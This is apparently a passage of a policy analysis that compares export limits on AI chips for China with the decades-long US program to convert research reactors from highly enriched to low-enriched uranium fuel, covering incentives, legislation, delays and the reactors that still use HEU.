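Some delays don't shrink no matter how many chips a company buys. For a single conversation on 16 H20s, Liu calculates that each token requires 0.6 milliseconds to fetch the parameters and 4.0 milliseconds to start the 122 exchanges between chips. Adding chips would shorten only the time spent fetching parameters.

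### Did the limits work?

One reading is that the limits were useful because they made training slower or more expensive. A company that has to train on H20s pays more than twice as much for the same arithmetic, or waits nearly a year for what others finish in two months, and a model that is a year late is usually obsolete. The behaviour of Chinese developers supports this reading, since they would have little reason to rent Blackwell chips in other countries, let alone smuggle them, if H20s were good enough. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, from November 2026, describes how badly tighter restrictions on those routes could hurt them.

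The Institute for Progress argues instead that the limit overlooked the importance of inference. It says officials wrote the rules when inference was a small part of developing advanced models, and did not update them once developers began using it to create training data and run reinforcement learning. In early 2025 it proposed restricting memory bandwidth as well, and the government did so for the H20 shortly afterward.

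The order for 1.3 million H20s was equivalent to about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic performance, but about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth. The Institute describes the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster, but it is comparing the number of chips. If Colossus had consisted of H100s, the two would have had about the same arithmetic performance.

The first reading seems right about pretraining on H20s, and the second about reinforcement learning and about serving a small number of users quickly. For a busy chatbot service, each is partly right, since the H20 is useful but Ant's results suggest that about four are needed to match one H100. The H800 is a failure on either reading, because DeepSeek trained a leading model on it with modest losses. This argument doesn't apply to the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic and beats it in memory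 bandwidth. Selling the H200 to China removes the handicap on training that the H20 imposed and leaves the number of chips sold as the only limit.

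## Why reactor owners and governments agreed to convert

Export limits on chips bind the seller. Nvidia had to redesign its products for China, while its customers only had to decide whether to buy them. Reactor conversion required much more of the recipient. The reactors belonged to foreign universities, companies and governments, many of which already held years' worth of HEU. Somebody had to persuade them to replace working fuel with fuel that was usually no better. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004) observes that the decision was ultimately up to the owners.

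Reactor owners and governments needed more than a suitable fuel before they agreed to convert. In July 2004, 66 reactors in the conversion program still used HEU. Existing LEU fuels would have worked in 35 of them, but only four had plans to convert. The National Academies concluded in 2016 that conversion depends at least as much on money, organization, diplomacy and politics as on technology.

The United States could offer owners who promised to convert HEU until the new fuel was ready, a place to send their old fuel, and money or technical help. Each offer was an incentive only for owners who needed it.

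### Control over the supply of HEU

Owners of large research reactors could not easily ignore American conditions, because they needed regular deliveries of HEU and few other countries sold it. American exports of HEU for research reactors abroad came to about 700 kilograms a year in the late 1970s, according to GAO. Von Hippel (2004), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Elimination of Highly-Enriched-Uranium*, estimates that a 10-megawatt reactor running at 80 percent of capacity needs new fuel containing about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 each year.

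Congress wrote such conditions into law in 1992 with the Schumer Amendment, named after Representative Charles Schumer. Its text, in Argonne National Laboratory's *"Schumer Amendment" to the Energy Policy Act of 1992* (1992), allows the NRC to license an export of HEU for a research reactor only if:

- the reactor cannot use any fuel enriched to less than 20 percent;
- the recipient has promised to switch to such a fuel whenever the reactor can use one; and
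- the US government is actively developing one.

The last condition binds the United States, which would lose the legal power to export HEU if it stopped working on new fuels. The United States therefore could not get a reactor owner to promise to convert and then leave the owner to find a fuel.

Under the law, a reactor "can use" a fuel if the conversion program has qualified the fuel and it permits "the large majority of ongoing and planned experiments" without a large percentage increase in the reactor's total operating cost. The program's own test of suitability is similar. An owner who signed agreed to accept some loss, but not to give up the reactor's work.

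The High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands used 38 kilograms of HEU a year, and it formally agreed to convert so that American deliveries would continue in the meantime. GAO attributes this decision to US policy, because the reactor regularly needed new fuel and somewhere to send its spent fuel. The operator of Belgium's BR2 made a similar promise when no suitable LEU fuel existed. More than twenty years later, the reactor's owner has submitted the safety case for an LEU fuel.

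It is hard to say how much the amendment reduced American HEU exports. They had already fallen to about 160 kilograms a year by 1990, two years before it passed, and were zero in 1995 and 1996. Von Hippel reports that 20 of 38 foreign HEU reactors of at least one megawatt were at some stage of conversion by 1995. Silicide fuel, which the NRC accepted in 1988, must account for much of this progress. The amendment probably mattered most to owners who were still putting off a decision or had to wait for a denser fuel.

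Owners with another supplier could avoid the conditions. By 2004, Russia had become an alternative source for the last few West European reactors that used HEU, and it did not attach similar conditions to its exports.

Owners who already had enough HEU could put off converting. In 2004, 20 foreign reactors that ran on American HEU could have switched to existing LEU fuels, but 14 of them had no plans to do so. Most had enough HEU for many years. Some reactors in France, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain had cores designed to last as long as the reactor, so converting would have meant discarding usable fuel the owner had already paid for.

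### Taking back spent fuel

A reactor has to replace its fuel long before all the uranium-235 is gone, so spent HEU fuel typically still contains more than half of its original HEU. Few research institutes have anywhere permanent to put this fuel, and it can sit in a cooling pool for decades, becoming easier to steal as its radioactivity declines.

The United States used to take back fuel it had supplied, but it let that policy lapse for HEU in 1988 and for LEU in 1992. Owners could no longer be sure that conversion would rid them of their old HEU. In 1996 the Department of Energy started a new return program, partly to encourage conversion.

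GAO's second *Nuclear Nonproliferation* report (November 2004) describes the program's terms. The program covered about 5,000 kilograms of HEU in 34 countries and about 15,000 kilograms of LEU, although LEU was much less dangerous. One of the new LEU fuels was difficult to reprocess, meaning to treat chemically before disposal, and some converted reactors could only get rid of it by sending it to the United States. If the program had accepted only HEU, the owners of those reactors would have lost their disposal route by converting.

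The department set its fees by the same reasoning. It charged reactors in rich countries at most $4,500 per kilogram of HEU and generally less for LEU, so that conversion would not raise their bills. It deliberately charged less than the full cost of handling the fuel. Reactors in other countries paid no fee, and the department covered most of their transport costs.

The offer to take back spent fuel was valuable to operators whose reactors produced a lot of it. The operator of Germany's FRJ-2 agreed to convert the reactor as a condition of sending its fuel back. By the end of 2014 the program had removed 1,264 kilograms of HEU, according to the National Academies.

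Others were less interested. In 2004, 23 countries still had American HEU, and reactor operators in 11 of them had not agreed to return all of it. Some did not want to pay for conversion, and in rich countries such as Austria, the cost of returning the uranium may have deterred them. Informal approaches to Iran and Pakistan failed.

The return program was due to end in 2009, which gave owners a reason not to delay. But the deadline was also a risk for owners who had already converted, because work on an LEU fuel that was easier to reprocess had fallen behind. In 2003 a group of operators asked for an extension, and in 2004 the Secretary of Energy announced that he intended to grant one. GAO suggested that a longer program might justify higher fees for LEU and lower ones for HEU. That would have recovered more of the cost, but it would have charged more to the owners who had cooperated early.

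### Paying for studies, fuel and equipment

Small reactors needed little new fuel and produced little waste, so neither supply conditions nor fuel return gave their owners much reason to convert. Many of these owners needed money. The operator of a small reactor in Jamaica told GAO that LEU would improve the reactor's performance but would cost $1.5 million, which the operator could not afford. The HEU already in the core might last another 20 years.

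The program gave such owners technical assistance, but in 2004 the Department of Energy's policy was not to buy LEU for foreign reactors that used American HEU. The department was willing to buy LEU for reactors that returned HEU to Russia, and had spent $4 million on fuel for one such reactor in Romania.

GAO recommended that the department consider further incentives, and the department agreed. It had just reorganized the program as the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, with a larger budget. NNSA's *Research Reactor Conversion* lists LEU fuel purchases, feasibility studies, and the safety analyses that regulators require among the agency's forms of help. The National Academies also mention payments for facility upgrades in connection with the Nuclear Security Summits, meetings of national leaders that ended in 2016.

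Conversions sped up after the reorganization. From 1978 to mid-2004, 39 reactors converted or began to, about 1.5 a year. From 2004 to 2008 the initiative converted 18, or 3.6 a year. No denser fuel became available for US-supplied reactors in those years, so technology does not explain their share of the increase. Extra money probably explains some of the overall increase, but Russia was also introducing a new LEU fuel for the reactors it had supplied, and governments had become more worried about nuclear terrorism. After 2008 the rate fell back to 1.5 a year, because many of the reactors that could use existing fuels had already converted.

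### Whether conversion reduced security costs

There is little evidence that owners spend less on guards and alarms after giving up HEU. Operators of converted American reactors told GAO that LEU had reduced their security concerns but had little effect on operating costs.

Any saving on security depended on whether the authorities required less protection for LEU. After September 2001 the US government tightened its rules for sites with large amounts of weapon-usable material. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico saved tens of millions of dollars a year by removing all of its material, which included closing two research reactors. Russia's 1997 regulations demanded practically the same protection for LEU as for HEU, so a Russian institute saved nothing on security by converting. Its staff could even lose by converting because, as von Hippel points out, the presence of HEU brought them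 higher salaries, longer vacations and earlier retirement.

Owners also disagreed about how great the danger was. In 2004 six American universities were willing to convert but did not consider it urgent, because they doubted thieves would want their fuel. One operator said that even experienced staff needed almost two days to reach the HEU inside its concrete enclosure. But operators in Ukraine said that conversion would remove the risk of theft. They also expected a tolerable loss of performance and similar running costs, and they had to order new fuel soon anyway.

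### The 1986 rule for American reactors

Foreign owners could reasonably ask why they should convert their reactors if American owners did not. In 1982, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced a policy of reducing the use of highly enriched uranium in the United States, partly to encourage other countries to do the same. Its *Limiting the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* (1986) made the policy a binding rule.

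Under the rule, a newly licensed research reactor can use HEU only if it has a "unique purpose" that cannot reasonably be achieved without it. An existing reactor has to replace its HEU once an acceptable LEU fuel is available and the federal government will pay. Until then, its fuel has to be as close to 20 percent enrichment as possible.

The Commission received more than 150 comment letters on its draft, many about money and lawsuits. Universities feared a conversion would let opponents of a reactor demand expensive hearings on its licence. The final rule therefore made NRC staff responsible for defending each conversion order, so the university did not have to take part. The Commission also said federal funding could cover new fuel, transport, safety studies and reasonable lost revenue during a shutdown. It estimated the measurable cost of converting all the affected reactors at $12 million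 to $16 million.

The State Department expected domestic conversions to have only "some marginal effect" on negotiations with foreign owners. It also saw no significant nonproliferation benefit in converting reactors with lifetime cores, which made up 16 of the 28 that the rule might affect. The Commission went ahead, arguing that domestic conversions would reduce the risk of theft and encourage foreign ones "in a symbolic way".

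The United States was slow to follow its own rule. By 2000 eleven university reactors had converted, at $0.4 million to $1.6 million each, but then the funding stopped. In 2004 six more universities that could have converted with existing fuel were still waiting for the Department of Energy to pay. Another university, which had converted in 2000, was still storing its old HEU because the department had not collected it.

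Commissioner James Asselstine warned in 1986 that the funding condition created a loophole, because a commercial reactor would never have to convert if the government did not pay. The General Electric Nuclear Test Reactor in California, for example, could technically run on an existing LEU fuel but was still using HEU in 2016. Until shortly before then, a legal dispute between the company and the Department of Energy had kept the conversion office from funding even a discussion of plans.

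The rule also did not apply to the department's own reactors, including the Advanced Test Reactor and the High Flux Isotope Reactor, two of the country's largest users of HEU. In the 1980s, while asking other countries to give up HEU, the department was planning a large new research reactor that would run on it. It abandoned the project in 1995, more because of the cost than because the reactor conflicted with what it was asking of other countries.

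The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to the government's online text, the eCFR's *Limitations on the use of highly enriched uranium*. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned for changes in 2008, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused in *Natural Resources Defense Council; Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (2010). No American reactor converted between 2009 and early 2016. The National Academies warned that this could make others question the country's commitment, the trade journalist Alissa Tabirian reported.

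There is little direct evidence that the 1986 rule changed any foreign owner's mind. Rival reactors' decisions may have mattered more. According to a former American official, the owner of South Africa's SAFARI reactor would not have cooperated without knowing that Petten, a similar reactor, was converting. If every producer converts, none loses customers to a competitor with cheaper or better fuel.

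### Naval fuel, isotopes and American credibility

Some nonproliferation specialists have argued that American military policy also made other countries harder to persuade. The United States kept hundreds of tonnes of HEU for weapons and warships while asking other countries to give up kilograms. In 2005 it announced it would withdraw 200 tonnes from its weapons stock, but it reserved 160 tonnes of that for naval reactors. This disappointed people who had hoped the announcement would encourage other governments to reduce their stocks.

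In April 2020, the Department of Energy announced that it would need to produce new HEU for naval reactors in the 2050s, after making none since 1992. *America Shouldn't Restart Production of Weapons-Grade Uranium* (Kuperman, 2020) argues that this would help countries such as Iran claim that they needed weapon-grade uranium for their own navies. Kuperman pointed out that French and Chinese naval vessels already ran on LEU, and that the US Navy had reported in 2016 that LEU might work in aircraft carriers. The Navy estimated that developing the fuel would cost $1 billion over 15 years.

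The US Navy had practical reasons for keeping HEU, which allows a submarine's core to last as long as the vessel. LEU would require either a larger reactor or a hatch for refuelling. In 2018 the secretaries of energy and the Navy told Congress that the United States should not pursue research on LEU naval fuel.

The use of HEU in naval reactors doesn't seem to have stopped many research reactors from converting. Petten and BR2 promised to convert while American submarines ran on weapon-grade uranium. When GAO asked in 2004 why foreign reactors had not converted, the operators it interviewed mostly cited existing fuel stocks and money, though operators would be less likely than a foreign ministry to complain about double standards. The critics concede that earlier reductions in the American weapons stock had won little additional support for conversion. If so, most owners were probably not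 thinking about the size of the stock. Kuperman's point about Iran seems stronger, because it concerns a government looking for a justification to enrich uranium rather than a reactor owner deciding which fuel to buy.

Congress had a more direct effect in 2005, when it relaxed the Schumer Amendment's conditions for exporting HEU to Canada and four European countries to make medical isotopes. Critics said this removed a major incentive to convert isotope production, disrupted efforts to agree on a common approach among the producing countries and stopped work on international guidelines for HEU. In *Energy Policy Act of 2005*, a Senate speech, the measure's sponsor, Burr (2005), replied that the new wording was still consistent with a move to LEU and that the supply of medical isotopes for American patients had to come first.

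The change was narrower than the criticism might suggest. Under the U.S. Code's *Further restrictions on exports*, producers could use the exported HEU only in a reactor that already ran on LEU fuel or had an agreement to convert to it. The exception covered the uranium targets from which producers extract isotopes, but owners still had to commit to LEU for the reactor's fuel. In 2013 Congress set a timetable for ending the exception.

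### What individual governments wanted

The National Academies describe several cases in which governments raised objections that the program had not expected, even though an LEU fuel was available and would hardly affect the reactor's work.

Chile was willing to convert its reactor only if it could make the silicide fuel itself. Foreign partners helped it build a factory, train the staff and qualify the fuel, and the whole process took ten years. Buying the fuel abroad would surely have been faster, but it would have left Chile dependent on a foreign supplier. By 2004 Chile was preparing to export LEU fuel.

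Mexico objected to a bilateral agreement with the United States, so the IAEA arranged the necessary agreements, inspected the fuel in France and Mexico, and acted as intermediary when the fuel changed hands. Mexico had also lacked the money to convert in 2004, so a different legal framework alone would not have been enough.

Libya worried about safety because no research reactor had yet used the Russian LEU fuel it was going to receive. An international fuel expert and a Libyan colleague checked quality control at the Russian factory. At the reactor, an international team helped install an underwater inspection system, a custom endoscope for examining the fuel's surface, and equipment that detects fuel leaks by testing the water along each fuel element, then trained local staff to use them. The Libyans could then monitor the fuel's quality themselves instead of relying on the supplier's assurances.

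China had built several very small reactors at home and in Ghana, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria. Each produced about 30 kilowatts and had a core containing roughly one kilogram of HEU enriched to more than 90 percent. None of these countries had committed to reducing its use of HEU. In 2005 the American program set up a project through the IAEA to study whether the reactors could convert, and every country that operated one took part. The study found that they could run on fuel enriched to about 12.5 percent, well below the LEU limit.

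The China Institute of Atomic Energy helped make the new cores. With American help, it also built a facility to measure and adjust each core before shipping it. The IAEA project prepared a general safety analysis that each operator could adapt. From 2011, a working group coordinated the conversions and the return of the HEU to China, and the first conversion was under way by 2016. The project would have been much harder without China, which had the original designs and was the obvious place to send the old fuel.

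The United States did not always have to supply the new fuel. Von Hippel notes that Argentina provided the LEU to convert a reactor in Iran, and China did the same in Pakistan. Iran and Pakistan had both turned down informal approaches about returning their American HEU, so a government might accept new fuel from one country while refusing to return old fuel to another.

### Reactors supplied by the Soviet Union

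The Soviet Union reduced the enrichment of the fuel it exported because it did not want its clients to have easy access to weapon material. It saw no proliferation risk in using HEU at home, since it already had nuclear weapons. It had switched most of the reactors it supplied abroad to 36 percent enriched fuel before funding ran out.

American and Russian institutes began working together on LEU fuels in 1993, but by July 2004 no reactor using Russian-supplied HEU had converted. Seven of them, all outside Russia, could have used LEU fuels that were already available or due within a year. Only one, in Ukraine, had a date for converting, and Argonne officials warned that its operators might order more HEU from Russia if the Ukrainian regulator did not approve the LEU in time.

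By then the United States, Russia and the IAEA had organized a program to return Russian fuel to Russia. The United States paid to transport and dispose of the HEU if the owner agreed to convert the reactor or close it. The offer was attractive to owners who were running low on fuel or storage space. Presidents Bush and Putin endorsed the conversion of reactors in third countries in 2005, which gave officials in both governments a reason to continue the work.

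The results were much better than the situation in 2004 had suggested. Hungary's reactor converted fully in 2009, after long analysis and fuel testing. The Czech Republic's followed in 2011 and Poland's in 2012, while Bulgaria closed its old reactor. According to the National Academies, nearly all civilian research reactors outside Russia that used Russian fuel had converted by 2016. The return program had taken 2,121 kilograms of HEU back to Russia, considerably more than the American program had recovered.

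Russia also had a commercial interest, because foreign reactors that converted could become customers for its LEU fuel. It showed much less interest in converting its own reactors, and cooperation on those collapsed after 2014. The work abroad lasted longer. In December 2014, when U.S.-Russian relations were already deteriorating, the program still moved 37.3 kilograms of HEU from Kazakhstan to Russia.

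### What the agreements had in common

Owners and American officials seldom wanted conversion for the same reasons. The National Academies describe reactor users and supporters of nonproliferation as two communities whose goals often conflict. But both wanted the reactors to keep working, and most owners did not need fuel that could be used in a bomb, which gave the two sides enough in common to bargain. Chile wanted a fuel industry and Libya wanted safe fuel, and neither aim required weapons-usable uranium.

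The bargain also required a replacement fuel that the owner could use. No such fuel existed when BR2's operator promised to convert, so a promise of future conversion was the most the United States could get. Pressure could not have brought conversion sooner without closing the reactor or severely reducing its performance.

Even willing owners with a suitable fuel often needed help. Jamaica's operator expected LEU to improve its reactor, and six American universities had no serious objection to converting, but none of them could do so until someone else paid. In some countries, equipment, training and an acceptable intermediary mattered as much as money. Because the obstacles differed, the National Academies recommend a flexible "toolbox" of incentives rather than a standard offer.

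The threat of losing HEU supplies worked best when it came with these benefits. Petten's owner had to give up HEU eventually, but it kept its reactor running, received fuel in the meantime and had somewhere to send its waste. The same terms would have been worth much less to an owner who could buy HEU elsewhere or who wanted HEU for its own sake.

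## The reactors that kept highly enriched fuel

By the end of September 2025, the conversion program had converted 111 research reactors and isotope plants or verified that they had shut down, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela* gave the same total in May 2026. In early 2020, the IAEA counted the two outcomes separately, with 71 conversions and 28 closures, according to NucNet.

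The number of reactors still using HEU is harder to determine. The IAEA put it at 72 in 2020, but that figure was probably out of date, because the National Academies had published the same number in 2016 and the program added nine conversions and closures to its total between 2016 and 2020. An older National Nuclear Security Administration page, *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*, counts five isotope facilities separately, so the program's total of 111 probably includes about 106 reactors, 16 more than in the 2016 study. If all 16 were among the 72, about 56 reactors still use HEU.

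The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020) counted 33 countries, plus Taiwan, that had got rid of all their HEU. As of March 2026, no country had eliminated its civilian HEU in the previous eight years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026). Venezuela did so shortly afterwards, but 24 countries still have HEU or separated plutonium.

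### What the total leaves out

A total that combines conversions and closures makes the program look more successful than it was. The program recorded 18 conversions and 6 closures from 2004 to 2008, then 9 conversions and 17 closures from 2009 to 2014, with 7 of those closures in Russia. The National Academies found that very few owners had closed a reactor because of efforts to reduce HEU. Most of the reactors closed because they were obsolete, had no work or cost too much. In some cases, computer models had replaced their experiments. The closures even included the two reactors of a Russian icebreaker, the *Rossiya*.

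Closing a reactor doesn't remove its fuel. Venezuela's RV-1 reactor shut down in 1991, but its last 13.5 kilograms of uranium stayed in the country until 2026 (Nuclear News, *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor*, 2026). Conversion can leave HEU behind too. The program counted the University of Michigan's reactor as converted from 1981, when the university loaded its first LEU assembly, but spent HEU stayed on the site until October 1987.

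The total also counts every reactor equally. One of the small Chinese-built reactors runs on about a kilogram of HEU for many years, while the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho uses about 120 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. In 2016 the National Academies asked the program to report conversions, closures and the amount of HEU at reactor sites separately. The overview in the department's 2027 budget request still gives the combined total.

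### From 2018 to 2035

In 2009 the program planned to convert its remaining 125 reactors by 2018. It expected to qualify dispersed uranium-molybdenum fuel by 2010 and the monolithic version, a solid foil, by 2011. By 2015 it had moved the completion date to 2035 and the date for qualifying monolithic fuel to 2022.

Some of the 17-year delay came from adding reactors to the program. Between 2009 and 2014 the number it planned to deal with rose from 129 to 200, partly because an earlier National Academies study had recommended including defence-related research reactors. But the replacement fuel had also failed tests and proved hard to manufacture.

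The National Academies partly blamed management for the delay. The program had chosen monolithic fuel without involving the companies that would have to make it, and had not seriously considered how to process scrap or dispose of spent fuel. Better management of technical risks would probably have shortened it.

The National Academies considered even the 2035 date "highly uncertain", mainly for political and other nontechnical reasons. The easier conversions were finished or under way. *Reactor conversions need time, not more money* quotes an official of the NNSA, the agency that runs the program, who told *Physics Today* that "a lot of what is left is really, really hard". North Korea would not discuss its reactors, and experts who met to compile the list of 72 could not say how many the country had.

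### The American high-performance reactors

Five large American research reactors still run on HEU: the Advanced Test Reactor, the High Flux Isotope Reactor, the National Bureau of Standards Reactor, and the reactors at the University of Missouri and MIT. A low-power critical assembly attached to the Advanced Test Reactor also uses it. (Another reactor in Idaho, called TREAT, needs an entirely different LEU fuel and is not part of the main effort.)

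The program's 2015 schedule had the High Flux Isotope Reactor converting in 2032 and the other four reactors by 2029. The 2032 date assumed a foil fuel that Oak Ridge has since dropped in favour of silicide. The 2029 date now looks too early. It assumed that tests of complete monolithic fuel assemblies would finish in 2024, five years before the last of the four reactors converted. The MIT reactor was still waiting for test results in 2026, so a similar interval would put the last of those conversions in 2031 at the earliest.

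The design work is further along. *Advances in Research and Test Reactor Plate Stability for LEU Conversion* (Wilson, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers have completed preliminary designs for the monolithic fuel elements. In June 2026, officials from the NNSA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) met privately to discuss the three reactors that the NRC regulates, at MIT, Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the National Bureau of Standards Reactor). The agenda in the NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026) included methods for qualifying the fuel and the capacity to make it, both of which the agencies were still working out four years after the target date for qualification.

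The Department of Energy asked Congress for $117.8 million for conversion and uranium supply in 2027, 18 percent less than it received for 2026. The department says Congress gave the high-performance reactors extra money in 2026, which the program will spend during 2027, so the cut may not slow the work. But the same budget line now also funds HALEU for companies building new kinds of power reactor. The budget overview gives no conversion date for any of the five research reactors.

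### BR2

Belgium's BR2 is the high-performance reactor closest to conversion. Its owner, SCK CEN, asked the Belgian regulator in April 2026 for permission to run on low-enriched uranium and hopes for approval in 2027. Until then, BR2 depends on 93 percent enriched uranium from the United States, which last approved an export licence for it in May 2023, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel* (2026).

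SCK CEN has only narrowly missed its most recent target for converting BR2, which Nuclear Engineering International reported was 2026. The reactor supplies about a quarter of the world's medical radioisotopes, so its owner and regulator have good reason to be careful with a new fuel. But it began operating in 1963, and the current safety reviews are meant to extend its life to 2036. If it converts in 2027 and closes in 2036, it will have run on LEU for about 9 of its 73 years.

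### FRM II

Most of the remaining reactors date from a time when HEU was the normal choice, but the Technical University of Munich designed FRM II after the conversion program had begun. It designed the reactor around the dense silicide fuel that the program had developed.

American officials objected to a new HEU reactor in a country they regarded as a partner in ending HEU use. Engineers at Argonne proposed an LEU version with a larger core and higher power, which they said would serve users about as well. The university argued that a redesign would take too long and cost too much. The United States would not supply the HEU, so the university obtained it from Russia, which did not require a promise to convert the reactor to LEU.

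The dispute then turned to deadlines. FRM II's 2003 operating licence required the university to lower the enrichment to 50 percent or less by the end of 2010. The authorities later extended the deadline to 2018, but the university missed that one too. The 50 percent limit was a compromise. The National Academies estimated that ordinary silicide fuel could meet it only if the core had more room for fuel.

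The university now plans to go directly to LEU with monolithic fuel. It has worked with Framatome on the conversion since 2019, mostly with Bavarian money, and the European Union is funding a related project worth €12.8 million. Framatome announced its first two test plates in November 2026, but irradiation tests of LEU plates will not start until 2028. Irradiation, cooling and examination would take until about 2030, and a regulator typically needs another one to three years. FRM II could therefore convert in the early 2030s if every test goes well, but that would be unusual for uranium-molybdenum fuel.

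There is little sign that other countries followed Germany's example, though American officials had worried that they would. *Nuclear Nonproliferation via HEU Minimization* (2025), a conference abstract, states that designers of virtually all new research reactors have chosen LEU. Experts at the Oslo meeting agreed that LEU could meet the needs of new high-performance reactors. Designing a reactor for LEU is easier than fitting LEU into a core designed around HEU, so FRM II's long delay results largely from the original decision to design it around HEU.

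### Russia's own reactors

In 2016 Russia had 32 of the 72 civilian research reactors that used HEU, more than any other country. About half were critical assemblies and similar facilities, which use up almost no fuel but can hold very large stocks of it.

Most of the Russian reactors could convert without a technical breakthrough. In 2012 Russia and the United States began studying whether six of them could convert. The study led to the conversion of one, the Argus reactor in Moscow, in 2014, and found that some of the other five could also convert. The National Academies concluded that most Russian research reactors could use low-enriched uranium without losing performance. A Russian study found the same for one large reactor, MIR.M1, but its owner had no plans to convert it.

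Six reactors and critical assemblies were harder to convert. One, SM-3, could not switch to LEU without losing performance. The institute that operates it passes its partly used HEU fuel to two smaller reactors, RBT-6 and RBT-10/2. Those two could run on LEU, but the institute did not intend to give up a convenient source of fuel, and it wanted to use both reactors to produce more molybdenum-99 for export.

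Russian officials preferred to keep the HEU and guard it. Since Russia already had nuclear weapons, the remaining danger was theft, and officials were confident in their security. That position is consistent, but it depends entirely on the guards, whereas LEU would be of little use to a thief even if the guards failed.

American money had partly made up for Russia's lack of interest in conversion until relations collapsed in 2014. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, stopped accepting American funds for work that was not among its own priorities. The US Congress and the Department of Energy stopped paying for Russian conversions, and the department restricted contact between its scientists and their Russian colleagues. Plans to convert four more reactors stopped.

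The National Academies saw two ways the number of Russian civilian reactors using HEU might still fall. Foreign buyers of Russian isotopes could insist on products made without HEU, or Russia could close critical assemblies that computer models had made unnecessary. Neither would require an agreement with Washington. Russia had no new civilian HEU reactors planned or under construction in 2016, so the total was more likely to shrink slowly than to grow.

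### Medical isotopes

The companies that make molybdenum-99 delayed converting with help from Congress. The 2005 exemption, which Senator Burr sponsored, let them keep importing American HEU for their targets. At the end of 2012, Congress passed a law to end those exports in seven years, with a possible extension if patients might face a shortage. The Department of Energy used the extension once, and the ban took effect in January 2022.

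Governments agreed at a 2012 symposium that the major producers would convert by 2015. The producers missed that date but have since finished converting, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. At the start of the century, the industry used 40 to 50 kilograms of HEU a year, enough for more than one bomb, but it now uses none in its targets.

The industry moved to LEU despite the exemption, though it finished only after Congress had set an end date. But the 2012 commitments came before the law, so the threat of a ban can't have been the only cause.

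Isotope production also still depends on HEU as reactor fuel. BR2 irradiates targets for the industry and uses about 29 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year as fuel, by the National Academies' figures. An isotope made from an LEU target may therefore still come from a reactor fueled with HEU, as much of the world's supply will until BR2 converts.

### The 2016 proposal for interim fuel

By 2016 the high-performance reactors faced up to two more decades on weapon-grade fuel. The National Academies proposed a temporary step: use ordinary silicide fuel, which was already on sale, and raise its enrichment only as far as each reactor needed. The study assumed that this would take five years, and estimated how much weapon-grade uranium each reactor would then avoid using before LEU was ready:

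| Reactor | Enrichment needed | Weapon-grade uranium per year | Years avoided | Total avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Test Reactor | 35–40% | 120 kg | 9 | 1,080 kg |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor | 35–40% | 80 kg | 12 | 960 kg |
| FRM II | 50–60% | 38 kg | 12 | 456 kg |
| Institut Laue-Langevin, Grenoble | about 27% | 55 kg | 7 | 382 kg |
| BR2 | about 27% | 29 kg | 7 | 203 kg |
| University of Missouri | about 45% | 24 kg | 7 | 168 kg |
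| National Bureau of Standards Reactor | about 25% | 13 kg | 7 | 91 kg |
| MIT | about 35% | 8 kg | 7 | 56 kg |

The total is about 3.4 tonnes. The two largest American reactors account for 60 percent of it, so most of the benefit would have come from persuading the US government to convert its own reactors.

The reactors would still have used HEU, and more of it by weight. Supplying the same amount of uranium-235 at the enrichments in the table would take between 8 and 9 tonnes of uranium. But by the National Academies' risk metric, fuel enriched to 45 percent or less would have provided more than half the benefit of conversion years earlier.

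The second part of the proposal could have mattered more. The United States had set aside about 20 tonnes of HEU for civilian research reactors, and the National Academies recommended diluting all of it to the lowest enrichment the reactors could use. Anyone who wanted weapon-grade material from it would then have had to enrich it again.

The main objection was that the United States had spent almost forty years telling other countries that civilian reactors should stay below 20 percent enrichment. If it accepted 40 percent for its own reactors, others might ask for the same. Operators would also have to convert twice, with two sets of safety studies and two licence reviews, and might treat the first conversion as sufficient.

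The Soviet experience partly supports this objection. The Soviet Union cut the enrichment of its exported fuel from 80 to 36 percent as the first of two planned steps, and the second took decades. But funding problems and the Soviet collapse contributed heavily to the delay. It is also unclear whether the reactors would have reached LEU any sooner if they had stayed at 80 percent.

The National Academies acknowledged that the proposal could weaken the 20 percent limit but replied that the alternative was to "do nothing" for two decades. Operators found it hard to take a deadline 15 years away seriously, and an earlier step might make them start planning. The NRC's 1986 rule already required American reactors awaiting LEU to keep their fuel's enrichment as close to 20 percent as possible. The proposal would have applied the same idea to the Department of Energy's reactors and to those abroad.

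The program continued to aim directly for LEU. The United States licensed another export of 93 percent fuel for BR2 seven years after the proposal, and FRM II was still waiting for its LEU fuel in late 2026. If all eight reactors had switched to the interim fuel by 2021, they would have avoided using about 1.8 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium by now at the rates in the table, or less if some were out of service for long periods. The delays since 2016 have strengthened the case for the interim step, because it would have saved up to 367 kilograms in each additional year. The National Academies' argument seems better than the objection, at least for reactors that were certain to keep using HEU anyway.

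### A new American reactor with HEU fuel

The Department of Energy has yet to convert its older reactors to LEU, and it is preparing a new one that will use HEU. The Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment at Idaho National Laboratory is a joint project with the reactor company TerraPower and the utility Southern Company. Its fuel is uranium dissolved in molten salt. Physics Today's *DOE plans bomb-grade uranium fuel for Idaho reactor* (2023) reports that the reactor would run for six months at 200 kilowatts, with more than 600 kilograms of HEU.

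This is more weapon-grade uranium than all eight reactors in the table use in a year. A reactor splits about one gram of uranium-235 for each megawatt-day of heat, so six months at 200 kilowatts would use up less than 40 grams. Nearly all of the HEU would remain afterwards, much as it does in a critical assembly.

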